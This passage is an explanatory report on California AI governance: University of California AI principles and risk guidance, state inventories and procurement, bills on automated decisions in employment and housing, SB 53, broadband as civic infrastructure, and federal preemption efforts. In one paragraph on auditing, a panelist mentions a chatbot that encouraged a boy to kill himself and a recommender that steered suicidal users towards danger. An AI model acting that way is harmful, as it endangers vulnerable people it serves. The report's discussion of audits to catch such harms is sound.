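According to the University of California, its president, Michael Drake, adopted the principles and related recommendations on 6 October 2021. The university then created a standing AI Council to carry them out. UC Davis set up its own council in May 2024.

The third recommendation became a risk guide for administrative AI. The UC AI Council lists five main risks for a first check and eight more for a full one. If a supplier refuses to provide information, staff should count that as a risk. They should also be wary of adding up scores, because several low scores can hide a dangerously high one. The guide is only advice, and each campus decides what to approve. In guidance current to June 2026, the University of California (2026) tells staff to "consider using" it. UC's standard contract terms are firmer and bar suppliers from using AI on the university's data unless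 the campus has consented in writing or the contract's statement of work explicitly allows it.

The public database has made the least progress. As a first step, the UC AI Council surveyed staff and faculty in March 2024 and received 264 responses describing 205 uses of AI. Its *Report of the Subcommittee on Transparency* (2024) flags 57 entries as possibly "high impact", among them tools for grading, clinical care and forecasting enrolment. Some proved less important on closer inspection. The survey cannot show how common AI is at UC, because respondents chose to take part and some employees feared that the council would use their answers to audit them.

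That fear is a reason to doubt that voluntary reporting will produce a full list. The University of California has published the survey report on its *AI Governance and Transparency* page, but the page has no list of tools that a student or patient could search. The university's *AI Communities* still lists documenting the riskier tools among the council's aims.

### How the state handles its own AI

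Newsom's September 2023 executive order told state agencies to prepare guidelines for buying and using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. In response, the CITRIS Policy Lab advised the state to train its staff and to cover all AI methods. Rules for generative AI alone would leave out most of the systems Crittenden described in 2025, including COMPAS, MiDAS and predictive policing software.

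Legislators had been working on the wider problem since at least 2019. AB 976, introduced that year, would have created a commission on AI in state government services. A CITRIS post described it as passed, but it never became law. AB 13, introduced for the 2021 session, was closer to the UC group's approach. It would have required an impact assessment before the state bought a high-risk automated decision system, but it also failed. In the 2023–24 session, the Legislature considered SB 892, which would have required a procurement standard and, in each contract, a completed risk assessment, risk controls and a procedure for monitoring incidents. It did not become law either.

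The legislature did pass AB 302 in 2023, which requires the California Department of Technology to inventory the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or propose to use, including the data involved and the steps taken to reduce harm. The inventory resembles UC's proposed database, but the law does not require agencies to assess a system before they buy it, so the inventory may reveal a bad purchase only after the system is in use.

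CalMatters found in 2025 that state agencies had reported no high-risk systems in the first inventory. That is hard to believe, because California's prison system has used COMPAS and its unemployment agency has used software to score claims for fraud. The law covers systems that assist a human decision as well as those that replace one, but agencies classify their own tools, and an official may assume that a system is harmless because an employee makes the final decision. At UC, staff described their uses of AI and a separate committee decided which might be high impact. The state and UC used different definitions, so their counts are not directly comparable, but the state could copy UC's method. Someone outside the agency that bought a tool should decide whether it belongs on the list.

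AB 302's definition of a state agency excludes the University of California, which has considerable independence under the state constitution. UC can therefore advise the state on inventories without having to complete one. Legislators often ask UC to do things they would require of other public colleges. The California State Assembly's *AB 2392* (2026) analysis, for example, describes a bill on training and procurement standards for generative AI. As amended in April, the bill required the community colleges and California State University to join a working group on the standards, and asked UC to join.

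## State AI laws, public research and internet access

California can set conditions in its contracts when it buys software, but it has to pass a law to change how a private employer or AI company behaves. Companies that sell across the country object to following different rules in each state. Crittenden's colleagues have argued in print that California should act anyway, because a state can try out a policy while Congress does nothing and because California's market is large enough to change what companies do elsewhere. Crittenden has not made this argument in print, although her public remarks touch on parts of it.

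### The state as policy laboratory

In a 1932 dissent, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis gave the best-known description of states as policy laboratories. He wrote that a single state could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Other states and Congress can copy a rule that works, and the state can repeal one that fails.

In their 2019 essay, Nonnecke and Cussins Newman relied more on the size of California's market. One of their examples was a 2018 state law against using an undisclosed bot, or automated account, to influence a sale or a vote in California. The law also covers companies based elsewhere, so they must follow the rule either just for Californians or everywhere.

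Whether a company follows California's rule everywhere or only in California depends on cost. Suppose it has 100 business customers, 12 of them in California, and following the rule costs $1,000 per customer. Extending the rule to the other 88 would cost $88,000, so the company would do it only if running a separate version for California cost more. A website can easily show a notice to Californians alone, but a developer that has written a safety protocol for an AI model, as SB 53 requires, is unlikely to write a different one for Texas.

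Brandeis's argument is weaker when companies extend a Californian rule to the whole country, because everyone then bears the risks of the experiment and researchers have fewer places left for comparison. Nonnecke and Cussins Newman saw a related danger, that other governments would copy badly drafted laws. They warned that federal bills modelled on the bot law would "further erode accountability and public trust". Critics had complained that the law did not make clear what counted as a bot or what platforms had to do about one.

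Their evidence of California's influence is mixed. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, Oakland adopted similar restrictions two months later, and members of Congress had four bills on the technology under way. Federal bills on bots and deepfakes also resembled California's. But the federal bills were only proposals, so they show that legislators borrowed ideas but not that they passed them into law. The two were right to expect resistance from Washington, where officials were already trying to revoke California's power to set stricter car-emission standards and to override its privacy law.

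### The 2025 panel

Jonathan Mehta Stein, not Crittenden, made this argument at the Sacramento panel in July 2025. According to Capitol Weekly's transcript, he recalled that California's emission standards had forced carmakers to improve and then spread across the country.

The moderator, Robin Epley of the Sacramento Bee, asked whether lawmakers would always lag behind technology. Crittenden agreed that they often do, and said policymakers and the public should become more nimble and think ahead about the next threat or opportunity. She thought the closer collaboration she called for was the only way to anticipate both the harms and the benefits. She did not explain how to turn that foresight into rules.

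Later she praised a report that researchers at Berkeley and Stanford had helped write in response to legislation on the most advanced models. She apparently meant the June 2025 report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. According to a California Assembly analysis, that report was part of the background to SB 53, so collaboration between academics and government did help produce a law. But the researchers were responding to a bill that had already failed, which makes this a weak example of thinking ahead.

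Stein cited the European Union (EU) as proof that industry, researchers and civil society can help write rules while a technology is still developing. He left open whether California should copy the EU's rules. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had found European officials worried about falling behind in technology. He wanted people affected by algorithms to help design and audit them. Mona Pasquil Rogers, who works on policy at Meta, was more concerned about small businesses. She said some owners in the Central Valley were just starting to use AI and had not heard of many of the proposals that could affect them.

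Rogers and Stein disagreed more sharply over elections. Rogers said that Meta worked with election officials and removed false information about voting, but that users should also question what they see. Stein replied that companies racing each other to market would never delay a chatbot by three months just because it got 5% of its answers about elections wrong. Crittenden's warning about chatbots' voting advice supported Stein's view of the problem, but she did not say that companies should delay their products.

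Crittenden came closest to proposing a rule when she talked about auditing. She mentioned a chatbot that had encouraged a boy to kill himself and an Amazon recommendation system that had steered suicidal customers towards further danger. She said such harms would spread without audits, but did not say who should carry them out or whether the law should require them.

Mario Guerrero, UC's legislative director, said from the audience that even the university worried about expensive AI legislation, and asked whether the state should phase in testing and audits. Crittenden apologised for not quite answering and described UC's AI principles instead. She said that UC, as the state's second-largest employer, had "quite a bit of leverage" with suppliers. Her point resembles the argument about California's market, except that the large customer is a university. UC's leverage helps with products it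 buys, but not with software that a landlord or private employer uses.

### Broadband as civic infrastructure

Epley also asked what a Californian model for technology and democracy should include. Stein talked about regulation that could adapt quickly, while Crittenden chose high-speed internet. She called it "an essential piece of civic infrastructure" because people increasingly need it for education, health care, work and taking part in public life. Speed matters as well as access, since a family's connection may be too slow for three children to attend online classes at once. The German Marshall Fund's *Broadband as Civic Infrastructure* makes much the same argument for treating internet access as a public concern.

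Crittenden had already examined how the University of California could help connect the state to the internet in *Building on UC Broadband* (Nonnecke, Siegel Singh and Crittenden, 2022). The paper cited a survey of UC undergraduates in which 40% of those with federal grants for low-income students were concerned about having reliable internet for remote learning, compared with 28% of other students. Nonnecke and Crittenden used the same figures in their June 2022 op-ed, *The University of California Can Help Close the Digital Divide. Here's How*, without mentioning that the survey dated from the height of the pandemic, when most teaching was online. The survey also measured students' worry about their internet access, not whether they lacked a connection.

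Much of the advice concerned UC's property, which includes more than 5,800 buildings and over 70 agricultural sites, many of them in areas that internet companies neglect. Nonnecke and colleagues wanted UC to list what it owned and try to serve its neighbours too, using long-range Wi-Fi or mesh networks, in which devices pass a signal from one to the next. They admitted that an earlier idea for rural service from the agricultural sites had stalled for lack of lasting funds.

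The op-ed's best suggestion was for UC's engineers to test how long fibre-optic cable would survive under traffic if laid by microtrenching, a cheap method that puts cable in shallow slots beside roads. The state's transportation department was considering the method but did not know how long the cable would last. The op-ed also proposed a "Connect California Corps" to help community organisations apply for broadband money, but that idea depended more on funding.

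By then, SB 156, which Newsom signed in July 2021, had provided $3.25 billion for a "middle-mile" network, the trunk lines that carry data between the wider internet and local areas. It also provided $2.75 billion for "last-mile" connections to homes and businesses. Crittenden said in July 2025 that about half of the middle-mile network had been built. She gave no source, and her estimate does not show how many homes had been connected, because homes also need last-mile connections, which a company or public body has to build.

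Even a finished network would leave some people offline. About two million California households, or 15%, had no broadband in 2020, according to *Achieving Universal Broadband in California*, from the Public Policy Institute of California. Some couldn't get a connection where they lived, but others couldn't afford one or hadn't signed up. To address cost, the op-ed suggested that UC list subsidy programmes in its admission offers and hiring packets, which may help people in the last two groups more than another trunk line would.

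### SB 607 and SB 53

In February 2026, Crittenden commented on SB 607 as a continuation of Scott Wiener's work on SB 53. The AI version of SB 607 would have changed very little. The law already let the four research institutes work on medicine, bioengineering and space "among other concentrations", according to CalMatters' *SB 607* (2026), and the bill would have added AI by name. AI is described in an analysis by the California Legislature (2026) as an "additional concentration area", but Crittenden told Saklawi that it was already part of the work of all four institutes.

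SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up CalCompute, a plan for a public cloud computing cluster. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed called for placing the cluster within UC as far as possible. The CalCompute plan somewhat supports Crittenden's view that Wiener wants to promote AI as well as restrain it.

CITRIS had a direct interest because it was an obvious candidate for the new concentration. Jeff Miller, who directs the institute at UCLA, thought the concentration would probably go to an institute that already specialised in related technology, and CITRIS is devoted to information technology. Saklawi's article identifies CITRIS as one of the four institutes, but *Crittenden comments on state AI research bill*, the summary of the interview on CITRIS's website, doesn't mention this, though many of its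 readers would know.

SB 607, which once covered environmental review, became law on 30 September 2026 as the Golden Gate Bridge measure and does not mention AI. CITRIS can continue its AI research under the old wording. Wiener had moved the research bond to SB 895, which mattered more to researchers because over $230 million in UC grants had been lost or suspended by January 2026.

### Bills on automated decisions

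SB 53 covers a few large developers. Other bills address the algorithms that Crittenden worried about, in housing, health care and employment, and have had a much harder time passing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's 2024 bill, AB 2930, would have required companies to assess automated decision tools for discrimination and to tell people when a tool affected an important decision about them. By the end of the session it covered only employment, and the Senate adjourned without voting on it.

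Bauer-Kahan's next attempt, AB 1018, was broader. It put duties on both the developers of automated decision systems and the companies and public agencies that use them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025). LAist reported that the bill had more than 70 opponents. In September 2025 she postponed the vote for a year to allow talks with the governor's office, according to StateScoop (2025).

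The reactivated bill was much weaker. The Orange County Business Council (OCBC) opposed it, but OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026) explains the changes clearly. Legislators removed the requirements for impact assessments and outside audits. They tied several remaining duties to an "adverse outcome", such as a refused application, and extended the deadline for certain notices from five days to 30.

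Under the last version of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), a landlord using software to screen tenants could have met its duty to give notice before a decision by posting a general statement on its website. After refusing an applicant, it would have had 30 days to explain what part the software played. The applicant could then have asked which personal characteristics the software had measured and where the data came from, and appealed. This would have helped someone whose file contained a mistake. It would have done less about bias, because a single applicant cannot see whether the software refuses one group more often than another. Detecting that takes data on many applicants, which the assessments and audits were meant to examine.

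AB 1018 was awaiting a final Senate vote on 30 August 2026, a day before the session ended. GovBuddy still listed no vote on 1 September, so the bill appears to have failed.

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers, Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. HR Dive reported that he shared the concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". That is a fair objection to making employers give notice of every scheduling program, but it doesn't apply to requiring a person to review dismissals.

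McNerney kept that check in SB 947, which the legislature passed in 2026. If an employer relied mainly on software to discipline or fire someone, a person would have to review and confirm the decision, and the worker could ask to see the data behind it, according to the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). The bill would start to apply in July 2027 if Newsom signed it, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), published before he made his decision.

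Alberto Rocha, who leads policy development at the Algorithmic Consistency Initiative, thinks California's AI employment laws rely too much on paperwork. In *California's AI employment laws look tough, but they leave workers exposed*, a guest commentary for CalMatters, he argues that a report months later does not help someone whom an algorithm has already rejected. He wants systems that block unlawful decisions as they happen. But someone would first have to tell the software exactly what counts as unfair, and reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict, as CITRIS's 2017 paper for cities explained. The rule could also be wrong, even if the system follows it perfectly.

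State agencies have gone further than the legislature. Mondaq's *California governor vetoes bill that would have required employers to provide notice* explains that since October 2025, civil rights regulations have barred employers from using automated systems to discriminate against applicants or workers. Privacy regulations on automated decisions begin to apply to businesses in January 2027. These regulations are the real test of rules for private automated decisions, because officials can study complaints and changes in company practice. AB 2930, AB 1018 and SB 7 show how lobbying and a governor's objections affect a bill, but not whether its rules would have protected anyone.

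### The patchwork objection and federal preemption

Businesses object that state laws, even good ones, are expensive to follow when they differ. OCBC made this complaint about AB 1018, pointing out that smaller firms have less money for compliance. A company that screens job applicants in ten states might have to follow ten definitions of an automated decision and send ten kinds of notice. A single national rule would avoid that expense.

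California accepts the same objection to a patchwork of rules when its own cities are involved. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risk, according to the bill text from the California Legislature. But it replaces them with a state rule. Defenders of state laws reply to the patchwork objection that Congress has no comparable rule, and that only the states can provide protection until it does. This reply is strong against a plan to cancel state laws without replacing them, but weaker against a federal law that offers similar protection.

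The first big attempt at preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would mainly have cancelled state rules. The US Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July 2025, a week before Crittenden's panel. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but expects the pressure to centralise power to continue.

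President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the money in a federal broadband programme. Nonnecke, Siegel Singh and Crittenden had expected California to receive at least $100 million from the same programme. The state's AI laws could therefore cost it some funding for internet access, which Crittenden considers essential to civic life.

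In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. The order can direct federal lawyers and withhold some funds, but it does not repeal a state statute. By late November, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling.

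Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. In May 2026, before a court had decided the matter, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. California's legislators made a similar cut to AB 1018 three months later. Both states kept the duty to inform people but dropped much of the duty to test the software.

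Congress has considered narrower forms of preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) explains that the draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte's office presented the bill as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules on catastrophic risk.

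The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That ban overlaps most with laws like SB 53. The bill would leave states free to set rules for businesses that use AI, to protect children and to decide what their own agencies buy. SB 947 would probably survive, since it regulates employers, and so would the purchasing rules UC's working group recommended.

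As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though a federal standard may follow. Trahan now wants federal law to act as a floor. If it gave developers 30 days to report an incident and California gave them ten, California's deadline would stand, whereas a federal ceiling would override it. It is harder to judge whether a state law that requires notice protects people more than a federal one that requires audits, and Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide such cases.
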